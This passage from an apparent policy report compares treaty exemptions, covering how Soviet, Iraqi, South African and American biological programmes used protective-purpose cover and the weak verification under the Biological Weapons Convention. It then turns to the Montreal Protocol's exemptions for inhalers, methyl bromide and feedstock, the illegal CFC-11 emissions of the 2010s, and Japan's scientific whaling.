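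The spare capacity exposed another gap in Article I, which covers agents and the weapons designed to use them but not idle fermentation tanks. A state could argue that it had built a large pesticide plant and would produce nothing forbidden unless war came. The Soviet Union could not have relied on this argument, because it also made and tested agents. But a government that built the capacity and waited to make agents might still get most of the benefit of a weapons program.

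### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 people began dying of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. American intelligence suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city. The Soviet explanation was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, and several Western scientists thought it might be true. One of them was Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons.

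The KGB removed the hospital records, but two local pathologists had hidden notes and tissue samples, which showed that victims had breathed in the bacteria. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson took a team to the city, interviewed the victims' families and mapped where each victim had been in early April. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from Compound 19. Farther south, animals had died along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April.

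The deaths fell in a straight line downwind of a laboratory, a pattern that bad meat would not have produced. Meselson's team identified 66 deaths. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* puts the toll at more than 100. The higher figure is possible given the missing records, but no list of victims supports it.

President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, told a Russian newspaper in May 1992 that military work had caused the outbreak. He had ordered an end to offensive biological work the month before.

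### Defectors and failed inspections

Western governments learned how large the programme was from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Britain and the United States then privately pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat institutes. At one of them, Vector in Siberia, an employee told a British visitor that the staff worked with smallpox, which only a laboratory in Moscow was supposed to hold, but managers quickly contradicted this. The visitors went home convinced they had seen a weapons programme, but their hosts had offered a peaceful explanation for almost everything.

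Soviet experts made a return visit in December 1991. Alibek, who was in the group, had spent his career believing that the United States was secretly doing the same work. He saw abandoned buildings at the old weapons sites and concluded that the American programme had ended. The convention had no inspectorate that could have shown him this earlier.

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's civilian sites and then their military ones. Western teams visited several Russian civilian sites in 1993 and 1994. Russian teams visited British and American ones, and asked pointed questions about a factory in Indiana that the US Army had built to make biological weapons and that the drug company Pfizer had bought after the Second World War. The three governments never agreed on terms for visiting military laboratories, and the visits stopped.

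Western inspectors have therefore never seen inside the main Russian military sites. New Paradigms Forum reports that Vladimir Putin is again denying that the programme existed. *Russia Biological Overview*, by the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes considerable uncertainty about whether Russia has dismantled the programme it inherited.

The Soviet state used the peaceful exemption as cover mainly in the civilian organisations. Biopreparat made real medicines, which explained its need for microbiologists, high-security laboratories and fermentation tanks, and its scientists could publish harmless parts of their research. The academy and the ministries gave similar cover to their own institutes. The cover also misled employees, many of whom knew little beyond their own task.

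The military part of the programme depended much more on secrecy. The Soviet army tested agents in the open air on Vozrozhdeniya Island in the Aral Sea. No vaccine programme could have explained those tests, so the army kept outsiders away. After the accident at Compound 19 in Sverdlovsk, officials lied that contaminated meat had caused the anthrax outbreak, but they did not try to justify the compound's work as protective research. A stricter definition of "peaceful purposes" would have made Biopreparat harder to explain, but it would not have affected the tests on the island.

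### Al Hakam and Project Coast

Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, when the UN Security Council made ratification a condition of the Gulf War ceasefire. By then it had built Al Hakam, a factory in the desert southwest of Baghdad, and used it to make anthrax and botulinum toxin for weapons. Iraq had kept the site secret during the war. When UN inspectors arrived in 1991, Iraqi officials told them it was an animal feed plant.

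The inspectors doubted that Al Hakam was built to make chicken feed. Its buildings stood far apart, as if to survive bombing, which was an expensive layout for a feed plant. The best evidence came from trade records, which showed that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria. Iraqi officials said that hospitals needed them to diagnose patients, but the country's hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the imports would have lasted them nearly two centuries.

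This was an application of the quantity test in Article I, and it worked. In July 1995, after four years of denials, Iraq admitted that it had produced agents at Al Hakam. The next month Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted that it had also filled bombs and missile warheads with agents. Inspectors supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996. However, the Security Council had given them powers that the convention gives nobody, including access to any site and the right to ask foreign suppliers for their records.

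South Africa joined the convention in 1975. Its army began Project Coast in 1981, and the project's stated purpose was defence. South African troops were fighting in Angola against forces with Soviet and Cuban support, and commanders feared that these forces might use chemical or biological weapons. Wouter Basson, an army doctor, ran the project through front companies. One of them, Roodeplaat Research Laboratories, looked like a private business that did research on animals and pesticides.

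Scientists from Roodeplaat told South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission in 1998 that they had prepared poisons and disease agents, hidden in things like chocolate, sugar and cigarettes, for use against opponents of apartheid. A court acquitted Basson of all criminal charges in 2002. He maintains that the programme was defensive, but testing protective equipment such as gas masks does not require poisoned chocolate.

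The fear behind Project Coast may well have been sincere at first, whereas Biopreparat's founders intended to make weapons from the start. The South African programme began as protective work and took on offensive work under the same managers and the same secrecy, and no outsider could notice the change. American and British diplomats did not challenge the government about it until 1994, as apartheid was ending.

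### The American projects revealed in 2001

On 4 September 2001 The New York Times revealed three secret American biodefence projects. In Clear Vision, the Central Intelligence Agency built and tested copies of a small Soviet bomb designed to spread biological agents. In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency assembled a small production plant in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy, and ran it with harmless bacteria to see whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a modified form of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to test whether the American vaccine would stop it.

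Officials argued that all of this was threat assessment, and that a country cannot protect itself against a weapon it does not understand. They pointed out that the copied bombs had no live agent or fuse. Government lawyers had also reviewed the work. They read Article I as banning devices designed "for hostile purposes", and held that the purpose here was defence.

Some officials in the Clinton administration had disagreed at the time, and arms control experts raised the same objections after the disclosure. They argued that the exemption for protective purposes applies to agents, and that the paragraph on weapons has no such exemption. The US government would probably not have accepted the same explanation from Iran. It had also left the projects out of the annual declaration that was supposed to describe its biodefence work.

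The critics have much the stronger argument about the bombs. If good intentions could make a biological bomb lawful, the treaty's paragraph on weapons would add very little to its paragraph on agents. Their case against Bacchus is weak, because the plant made nothing harmful. Jefferson is the hardest to judge, because a small sample for testing a vaccine fits the word "prophylactic", but making a new threat to study it still creates that threat. The secrecy did more damage than any single experiment, because other governments had no way to learn the limits of the work.

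Weeks after the disclosure, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the anthrax came from lawful protective research.

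The attacks also led to much more of that research, which widened the exemption lawfully and in public. American spending on civilian biodefence rose from well under $1 billion in 2001 to several billion dollars a year, and many more laboratories began to handle dangerous agents.

Russia has since exploited the vagueness of the exemption. In 2022 it accused the United States of running a weapons programme through laboratories in Ukraine that received American money for disease surveillance, and made the treaty's first Article VI complaint to the Security Council. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation; three members voted against and ten abstained. Lucas Fluegel of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace calls the accusations disinformation in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel 2025). Inspectors with regular access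 to the laboratories could have answered the accusations with more authority than the American government could.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

The parties had tried to create an inspectorate. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol to the convention that would have bound the states that joined it. In March 2001 the chair of the talks, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a compromise text of about 200 pages. States would have declared their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. Inspectors would have made short visits to a random selection of these, and any member could have asked for an investigation of a suspected breach.

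The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. According to SIPRI, it objected mainly that the protocol would not check compliance effectively, would give cheats political cover by letting them claim to comply, and would expose the secrets of biotechnology companies and biodefence laboratories. *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002) reports that many governments knew Washington disliked the draft, but few expected it to reject the negotiations as well.

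The objection that inspections can provide cover for a weapons programme has some historical support, since clean inspection reports made Iraq's nuclear programme look harmless before 1991. The visits to Vector and Al Hakam suggest that biological inspectors are much better at forming a justified suspicion than at proving it. If verification means proof, the American government was right that the protocol would not have provided it.

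But the alternative was no inspection. Under the protocol, a country with something like Biopreparat would have had to either hide dozens of sites or declare them, and for each declared site it would have had to prepare a false story and train staff to repeat it to visitors. Someone at any of these sites could have made a mistake, as the employee at Vector did. The objection about protecting biodefence secrets also looked different after the public learned in September what some of those secrets were.

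In December 2001 John Bolton, an American under secretary of state, asked the parties to end the negotiators' mandate. The review conference suspended its work for a year. The talks operated by consensus, so one country could stop them. CBW Events (2025) notes that some delegates had wanted to carry on without the United States.

### Voluntary declarations

The parties are left with a system of annual declarations, known as confidence-building measures, that they agreed on in 1986. Governments fill in forms about their high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks of disease and past weapons work. The commitment is political, so a government that submits nothing is not breaking the law.

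Many send nothing. The parties submitted 106 declarations in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, which is about 60% of the membership, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). The treaty's small support office in Geneva gave further figures in August 2025, in a briefing recorded in United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025):

| Measure | 2020 | 2025, by mid-August |
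|---|---|---|
| Declarations in by the April deadline | 39 | 67 |
| Countries declaring for the first time | 1 | 9 |
| Countries that had never declared | 62 | 35 |

More countries are sending declarations, but these would be a weak check even if every country sent one. Nobody verifies them, and in 2025, 65% of the governments that declared shared their forms only with other parties to the convention, so outside researchers could not read them. When the office surveyed about 60 of the officials who handle the forms, 29% said they never looked at another country's declaration, 30% said they hardly ever did, and only 7% said they read them regularly.

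The forms have barely changed since 1991. The support office stresses that they are not designed to assess compliance. They may be most useful to the governments that fill them in, because officials have to find out where their country's laboratories are before they can list them.

### AI-assisted verification and the talks of 2025 and 2026

In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention, and verification returned to the agenda for the first time in two decades. The United States had stopped the protocol, but on 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the country would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel reports that Russia called the idea brilliant.

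The administration published no plan or paper on how the system would work, and the fullest explanation came at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments complete their declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, he mentioned verification itself only in his last paragraph, and did not connect it to AI there.

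Some of these uses are sensible. Software that compared declarations with trade data and scientific papers might have quickly picked out Iraq's 39 tonnes of bacterial nutrients. But it could only work with records that somebody had collected, and a government with a secret programme would try to hide the incriminating ones. Fluegel finds both enthusiasm and scepticism about AI among specialists, but none who think it could fill the gap alone. Since the same equipment can serve medicine or weapons, people would still have to inspect sites in person.

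The parties' annual meeting opened on the day of the American event and closed the same evening. Russia raised procedural objections, as it had in the two previous years, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). The working group had failed to finish its report that month, so it scheduled three more weeks of talks for 2026.

By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the draft report. Any party can go back on this provisional agreement if the whole text fails. Iran and Russia have raised the most objections. The United States, despite Trump's speech, questioned references to "legally-binding" verification, and India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to every party. Transfer controls also remained deeply contested, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is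 Working to Keep Up* (2026).

The last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, and the group reports to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The draft would create a body to advise on science and another to organise cooperation under Article X. It would also set up a further working group to discuss possible verification measures.

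## Essential-use and other exemptions in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is an environmental treaty, so a government that breaks it gains cheap refrigerant or foam rather than a weapon. It is a useful comparison for arms control because it contains several kinds of exemption. One fell from almost 14,000 tonnes a year to zero, while another now covers almost two million tonnes a year.

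The protocol limits how much of each ozone-destroying chemical a country may produce and import. It does not limit use, so a company may keep using stocks it bought before a ban. Developed countries had to stop producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known group of these chemicals, by 1996, and developing countries by 2010.

| Exemption | Who approves it | Limit on the amount | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
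| Essential uses, such as asthma inhalers | The parties, on request | Set in each decision | End of the approved year |
| Critical uses of methyl bromide, mainly on farms | The parties, on request | Set in each decision | End of the approved year |
| Laboratory uses | The parties, once for everyone | None, but strict packaging rules | None since 2019 |
| Methyl bromide for treating traded goods | Each government | None | None |
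| Feedstock for making other chemicals | Each government | None | None |

### The test for an essential use

The parties agreed on a test for essential uses at their 1992 meeting in Copenhagen. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*, a use is essential only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and if there is no alternative that is technically and economically feasible and acceptable for health and the environment.

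Passing this test justifies new production only if users have taken every economically feasible step to reduce their use and emissions, and if existing or recycled stocks are too small or too impure to meet the need.

Nasal steroid sprays show how the test works. They treat a medical condition, but patients could use water-based sprays instead of ones propelled by CFCs. Although some patients disliked the taste and smell of the water-based sprays, the parties had never exempted the CFC sprays since the general ban, according to the FDA, the American drug regulator. Asthma inhalers qualified in 1996 because most patients had no adequate substitute.

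### How a nomination works

According to TEAP's *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2005), a company that wants an exemption has to persuade its own government to submit a nomination by 31 January of the year in which the parties will decide.

TEAP is the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a group of experts who advise the parties. It passes the nomination to a specialist committee, which can question experts named by the government. By 30 April the panel either recommends the nomination or reports that it cannot. A working group of the parties then discusses the nomination, and the parties decide at their annual meeting, where they can attach conditions.

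For example, in 1997 the parties decided how much CFC American inhaler makers could have for 1999. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VI* lists 2,539.7 tonnes of CFC-12, 1,085.3 tonnes of CFC-11 and 280.8 tonnes of CFC-114, a total of 3,905.8 tonnes. CFC-12 pushes the medicine out of the can, and the other two dissolve or suspend it.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then divided the American total among companies. EPA's *Essential Uses of CFCs for Metered-Dose Inhalers* explains that the agency could not allocate more than the parties had authorised. Each company still had to find a supplier, because an exemption allows production but doesn't require anyone to produce. Governments include production and imports under an exemption in their annual data reports. If a need arises between meetings, the treaty's secretariat can approve up to 20 tonnes after consulting the panel.

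Companies had to forecast their needs well over a year ahead, which gave them a reason to ask for too much. Regulators corrected some of the excess. The parties approved 3,188 tonnes for Britain for 1996, but the European Commission allowed only 2,171 tonnes to be produced for British inhaler makers, according to Hansard (1997), the record of the British parliament. For 2007 the parties approved 1,000 tonnes for the United States, but EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* allocated only 167.

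### CFCs in asthma inhalers

In the late 1990s the world used about 500 million CFC inhalers a year, containing some 10,000 tonnes of propellant, according to the European Commission's *Strategy for the phaseout of CFCs in metered dose inhalers* (1998). That is about 20 grams per inhaler, nearly all of which ended up in the air.

UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions* lists the tonnes of CFCs that the parties approved:

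| Year | Tonnes | Year | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 13,870 | 2006 | 2,039 |
| 1997 | 13,531 | 2007 | 1,928 |
| 1998 | 11,989 | 2008 | 937 |
| 1999 | 9,882 | 2009 | 682 |
| 2000 | 8,367 | 2010 | 2,488 |
| 2001 | 6,793 | 2011 | 1,263 |
| 2002 | 7,134 | 2012 | 908 |
| 2003 | 7,049 | 2013 | 696 |
| 2004 | 7,720 | 2014 | 532 |
| 2005 | 3,321 | 2015 | 258 |

Most of these CFCs were for inhalers, but the totals include a few other uses. For example, 75 of the 258 tonnes for 2015 were for Russia's space industry, and the rest were for Chinese inhalers.

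Developing countries had to stop ordinary CFC production in 2010, so their inhaler makers needed exemptions for the first time. The jump that year therefore does not mean that the parties relaxed the test. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Essential-use exemptions approved by the Meetings of the Parties* shows that nine developing countries received a total of 2,064 tonnes. Russia and the United States, the only other countries with an exemption that year, together received 424 tonnes.

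Actual use was lower than the approved amounts. In *SUCCES FOR THE REPLACEMENT OF CFCS BY HFCS IN PHARMACEUTICAL AEROSOLS*, the industry association EFCTC puts actual use at about 10,000 tonnes at its 1997 peak and 300 tonnes in 2013.

### What ended the inhaler exemption

The main reason was that manufacturers developed substitutes. Some patients switched to dry-powder inhalers, and others to inhalers that use hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone. Reformulating an inhaler was difficult because the new propellant had to produce particles small enough to reach the lungs. Regulators then had to approve each product as a new medicine. The European Commission expected the EU to stop needing CFC inhalers by 2003, but the EU was still receiving exemptions in 2009.

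Substitutes alone might not have ended the exemption quickly, because a company with a profitable CFC inhaler had little reason to withdraw it. The parties therefore made exemptions harder to obtain.

In 1996 the parties to the Montreal Protocol decided that companies seeking CFCs must show that they were working on alternatives and educating doctors and patients about them. They also agreed that governments should ask companies not to mislead customers about CFC-free products. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Review of essential-use decisions* (2008) reproduces the text.

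In 2000 the parties added a cut-off date. A CFC inhaler that a developed country approved for sale after 31 December 2000 would not count as essential unless that product itself passed the 1992 test. This stopped companies from launching new brands merely because older ones had qualified. A government could also declare that a particular drug no longer needed CFCs, and exporting countries then had to reduce their exemption requests for inhalers sold in that country.

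UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XV/5*, from 2003, required each developed country seeking an exemption to submit a plan for phasing out CFCs in inhalers whose only active ingredient was salbutamol, a common drug for relieving asthma attacks. The plan had to include a date after which the country would stop requesting CFCs for such inhalers sold in developed countries. If a country did not submit its plan in time for a working group meeting in mid-2005, the parties would approve no further CFCs for any of its essential uses, including other medicines.

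Approved amounts fell by 57% between 2004 and 2005. The threat in Decision XV/5 cannot fully explain this, because the parties had settled most of the 2005 amounts before the deadline for submitting plans. But companies knew the deadline was coming, and the new inhalers were already on sale. The decision probably had more influence on the last few years of the exemption, when governments needed a date for ending sales of familiar products. The United States, for example, banned the sale of CFC salbutamol inhalers from the end of 2008.

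The change left patients in the United States without cheap generic salbutamol inhalers for about a decade, because patents protected the new ones. APCTT's *Complete phase-out of ozone-depleting CFCs* (2016), from a UN technology centre, nonetheless describes the substitutes as affordable and available worldwide. Under the 1992 test, an alternative can be economically feasible even if it is considerably more expensive.

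No CFC exemption has applied since 2015, but the procedure still exists. EPA's *Exemptions for Essential Uses of Chlorofluorocarbons for Metered-Dose Inhalers* notes that American law would allow a new exemption.

### Why aircraft may need the procedure again

The next exemption requests may be for halon 1301, a gas that puts out fires in aircraft engines and cargo holds. Airlines rely on recycled halon that was produced before the ban. TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) estimates that supplies will run out in about 2035, give or take four years. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's July slides, *OEWG 48 2026 Progress Report* (2026), state that aircraft now in production will depend on halon 1301 for at least 50 years.

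A nomination would be difficult to write because aircraft cross borders and have their extinguishers serviced abroad, whereas a manufacturer can estimate the needs of an inhaler factory in one country for a given year. The panel lists 123 major maintenance sites worldwide. It warns that individual governments will not be able to calculate their annual needs and suggests that the parties consider changing the procedure.

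### The laboratory exemption

Chemists need small amounts of banned substances for tasks such as calibrating the instruments that measure those substances in the air. Separate yearly requests for each use would be impractical, so in 1994 the parties approved a general exemption for laboratory and analytical uses.

The exemption's conditions make the chemicals inconvenient for other uses. Carbon tetrachloride and most CFCs must be at least 99.5% pure. Suppliers may sell them only in resealable containers or gas cylinders smaller than three litres, or in glass ampoules of at most ten millilitres. The label must state that they are only for laboratory use and that any surplus should be recycled or destroyed. A manufacturer that wanted a tonne of carbon tetrachloride as a cheap solvent would have to buy more than 200 of these containers at laboratory prices.

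The parties also removed particular uses without reopening the whole exemption. In 1995 they made clear that it did not cover refrigeration equipment in laboratories, cleaning electronic parts, preserving archives or sterilising materials. In 1999 they decided to exclude three more uses, starting in 2002: testing water for oil, testing road materials for tar, and developing fingerprints in forensic work. They later removed a test for organic matter in coal.

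China was still using carbon tetrachloride to test water for oil when its permission to do so under the laboratory exemption expired, so it had to request an essential-use exemption. The parties approved 80 tonnes for 2015, 70 for 2016, and 65 each for 2017 and 2018, while China switched to a test that used a different solvent. It made no further requests.

In 2019 the parties extended the laboratory exemption indefinitely. They can still remove individual uses from it, but nobody has to justify renewing the whole exemption every few years. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel reported no significant developments in laboratory uses in 2026.

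### Methyl bromide on farms

Methyl bromide is a poisonous gas that growers injected into soil to kill insects, weeds and fungi before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Developed countries had to stop producing it for ordinary uses in 2005, and developing countries in 2015, but farmers could seek a critical-use exemption.

The test, which the parties adopted in 1997, resembles the one for essential uses but takes more account of business. A government must show that losing methyl bromide would cause "a significant market disruption" and that users have no feasible alternative. It must also show that it is trying to develop alternatives.

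The United States made by far the largest requests. In 2003 the parties could not agree on them and had to hold a special meeting the following March. They eventually approved about 9,600 tonnes for American users for 2005, the first year of the ban. This was more than the 2004 limit of about 7,700 tonnes on American production and imports, although some of the exempted gas had to come from stocks.

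American growers argued that alternatives worked less well on their soils and that local rules restricted the use of some substitutes. Critics thought the government was protecting an industry that had failed to prepare. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, sued, arguing that the United States was allowing new production even though companies held large stocks. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that the parties' decisions were political commitments that American courts could not enforce. The annual process therefore depended on governments wanting to comply.

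It still worked, although slowly. The panel examined each crop every year, growers adopted other fumigants and methods, and the amount approved for the United States fell to about 235 tonnes for 2016, the country's last year with an exemption. Other governments continued to make small requests. According to TEAP, the last one came in 2025 and there were none in 2026.

### Methyl bromide on traded goods

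The protocol does not limit methyl bromide for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment. Quarantine treatment kills pests that a country wants to keep out, such as beetles in imported logs. Pre-shipment treatment takes place shortly before export to meet official pest rules, which can cover pests other than quarantine pests. Governments report the amounts but need no approval from the other parties.

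Countries reported using about 8,000 tonnes of methyl bromide for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment in 2024, including 1,706 tonnes in India and about 1,600 in the United States. Reported use has fallen by about a fifth in recent years, but the amount of methyl bromide in the air stopped falling around 2019. The Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) estimates that these treatments still release 6,000 to 7,000 tonnes a year, about as much as governments eliminated through the critical-use process.

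The United States has also widened the exemption by counting soil treatment in plant nurseries as quarantine use, which TEAP reports no other country does. Other governments treated this as a controlled use and ended it through the critical-use process. A nursery that fumigated its soil to produce healthy strawberry plants might need the parties' approval in Australia but not in the United States. The panel's 2009 figures show up to 1,476 tonnes of this use in the United States. It has apparently fallen since, but the panel has no accurate current figure.

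There is a good argument for keeping some of the exemption. An invasive insect can destroy forests or crops, so a government needs a treatment it knows will work. An exporter may also have no choice. India, for example, requires methyl bromide treatment of logs from Uruguay. An annual limit could strand a shipment if an outbreak increased demand.

That argument is weaker for pre-shipment treatment, for which TEAP says several alternatives work at least as well and are safer. The panel has suggested that the parties consider limiting the exemption to quarantine. Some countries have made large reductions without a treaty limit. China used about 300 tonnes a year on wooden packaging between 2012 and 2014, but 2 tonnes in 2023, because it switched to heat treatment. New Zealand's total use fell from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024. Part of that drop came from moving treatment to India, where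 workers now fumigate some New Zealand logs on arrival.

The supply may shrink for commercial reasons too. The only American producer has said that it will stop production at the end of 2026.

### Feedstock

Feedstock is a chemical that a factory turns into another chemical. For example, manufacturers use HCFC-22, once a common refrigerant, to make the non-stick plastic PTFE. The protocol's definition of production leaves out any amount used entirely for this purpose:

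counted production = total production − feedstock − quarantine and pre-shipment use − amount destroyed

A country can therefore report zero production under the treaty's limits while its factories make large amounts for use as feedstock. TEAP put reported feedstock use in 2024 at 1,947,949 tonnes, including 990,395 tonnes of HCFC-22 and 343,035 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride.

The exemption is much less damaging than these figures suggest. NRDC says it is based on the premise that the factory consumes all of the feedstock, so none reaches the air. An inhaler, by contrast, releases its propellant whenever a patient uses it.

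Factories leak some of the chemicals they use as feedstock, so the premise is not quite true. Weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys per tonne, feedstock use in 2024 was equivalent to about 631,000 tonnes of CFC-11. If 2.2% of that escaped, it would destroy as much ozone as releasing all the CFCs allowed for essential uses in 1996.

Leakage varies by chemical and factory, and TEAP says that good equipment can keep it very low. But its model of halon 1301 matches measurements of the air when the leakage rate is set at 26% of the halon made as feedstock. Producing HCFC-22 also creates HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, and scientists find more HFC-23 in the air than they would expect from countries' reports.

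Feedstock use has grown as the ordinary uses of these chemicals have disappeared. Weighted by ozone damage, it rose from about 329,000 tonnes in 1998 to a recent peak of 685,000 in 2022. This growth is lawful, and most of it comes from demand for plastics and newer refrigerants. Requiring a yearly nomination for every factory would heavily burden an industry of this size. Rules on leaks would be easier to justify, because they would address the harm without limiting a country's plastic production.

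The parties have been slow to agree on tighter controls. They adopted a decision on feedstock in 2024, but IISD, which reports on environmental negotiations, says they postponed another in November 2025. In November 2026 they encouraged governments to voluntarily share measurements of HFC-23 in the air and asked their scientists for further analysis, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat.

### Illegal CFC-11 in the 2010s

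CFC-11 used to be a common ingredient in insulating foam. Countries reported almost no production after 2010, so scientists expected its concentration in the air to fall steadily. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half since 2012.

Scientists can estimate emissions from such measurements because they know roughly how fast CFC-11 breaks down:

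emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount that breaks down

Suppose the air contains 5.4 million tonnes of CFC-11 and about 104,000 tonnes break down each year. If the total falls by 50,000 tonnes in a year, emissions must have been about 54,000 tonnes, and if it falls by only 37,000, they must have been about 67,000. Montzka and colleagues found an increase in emissions of roughly this size and concluded that it probably came from new, unreported production in eastern Asia.

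In the same year, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted making foam with CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal substitutes. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol compared bursts of CFC-11 at monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan with wind patterns, and traced much of the increase in emissions to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, which accounted for at least 40% of the global increase.

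At the parties' request, TEAP (2019) published a special report on the emissions that September. China inspected foam companies, closed illegal workshops and supervised carbon tetrachloride producers more closely. The workshops it reported finding were too small to explain the measured emissions, so no one has publicly identified the main producers. But by 2019 global emissions were about 18,000 tonnes a year below their 2014–2018 average, and those from eastern China had returned to roughly their earlier level.

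No exemption allowed anyone to make CFC-11 for foam, and the companies hid the work instead of claiming a permitted use. The feedstock exemption may still have helped them indirectly. Producers usually make CFC-11 by reacting carbon tetrachloride with hydrogen fluoride, using about 1.1 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride per tonne of CFC-11. Illegally producing 50,000 tonnes a year would require about 56,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, about a sixth of reported feedstock use in 2024. A large legal trade makes diversion easier, although no public evidence shows exactly where the illegal producers got their supply.

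Annual reports from governments did not reveal the illegal production. Scientists discovered it because CFC-11 escapes into the air and mixes around the world, and because two monitoring stations happened to be downwind. Many regions have no such station. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the parties discussed building more, particularly in developing countries, but could not agree on arrangements for the host countries. They also did not agree on measures to improve reporting and combat illegal trade, which they will discuss again in 2027.

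## Scientific whaling and the 2014 judgment against Japan

Unlike CFC exemptions for inhalers, permits to kill whales for research under the 1946 whaling convention do not need other countries' approval. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, ruled by twelve votes to four that Japan had issued such permits unlawfully. No international court has examined any of the nuclear, chemical or biological exemptions in this much detail.

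### What Article VIII allows

The convention's members belong to the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which sets catch limits in an annex called the Schedule. A change to the Schedule binds every member that does not formally object.

Article VIII lets any member government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", with whatever limits on numbers and other conditions the government "thinks fit". It applies "notwithstanding anything contained in this Convention", and catch limits do not apply to whales killed under a valid permit. The government must report each permit to the IWC at once, but does not need the IWC's consent.

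The article also requires whalers to process the carcass as far as practicable and lets the government decide what happens to the proceeds. This avoids waste, but it also gives a research programme meat to sell. Australia, Japan and New Zealand all accepted in the court case that such sales are lawful.

The exemption was older than the convention, as governments had already agreed on research permits in 1937, according to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 31 March 2014* (2014). It made sense because, as the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 2003-2* (2003) points out, there were few alternatives to lethal research in 1946. A biologist who wanted to know what a whale had eaten had to open its stomach. Researchers can now also take a small skin sample from a living whale or track it by satellite.

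Since 1979, governments have had to send proposed permits to the IWC's Scientific Committee before issuing them. The committee can criticise a proposal but cannot block it. When its members disagree, it generally does not adopt the majority's view, so a government with a few supporters on the committee can usually avoid a formal rejection.

### Research catches before and after the moratorium

In 1982 the IWC voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. Until then, governments had used Article VIII sparingly. *The whaling issue* (Clapham, Childerhouse and colleagues, 2007) reports that Japan killed 840 whales for research between 1954 and 1986, or about 25 a year. A comparison in *Further Scrutiny of Scientific Whaling* (Brownell, Tillman and colleagues, 2000) implies that all other countries together killed roughly 2,200 between 1949 and 1987.

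The International Whaling Commission's *Total catches* lists catches since the moratorium. Adding up the whales killed under research permits gives these totals:

| Country | Years with permit catches | Whales killed |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1987–2019 | 17,637 |
| Iceland | 1986–1989, 2003–2007 | 562 |
| Norway | 1988–1990, 1992–1994 | 289 |
| South Korea | 1986 | 69 |

Japan killed about 95% of the whales taken for research after the moratorium. It averaged about 550 a year, 22 times its rate before the moratorium. Its catch peaked at 1,243 in 2005, counting the Antarctic season that began that year.

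Iceland had not objected to the moratorium, so it could not continue commercial whaling. It killed about 90 whales a year under research permits from 1986 to 1989 and exported most of the products to Japan, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024). The IWC had recommended in 1986 that countries use meat from research whaling mainly at home. Brownell and colleagues found that Japan imported 4,036 tonnes of this meat from Iceland between 1987 and 1991, about 11 tonnes for each whale killed in Iceland's programme.

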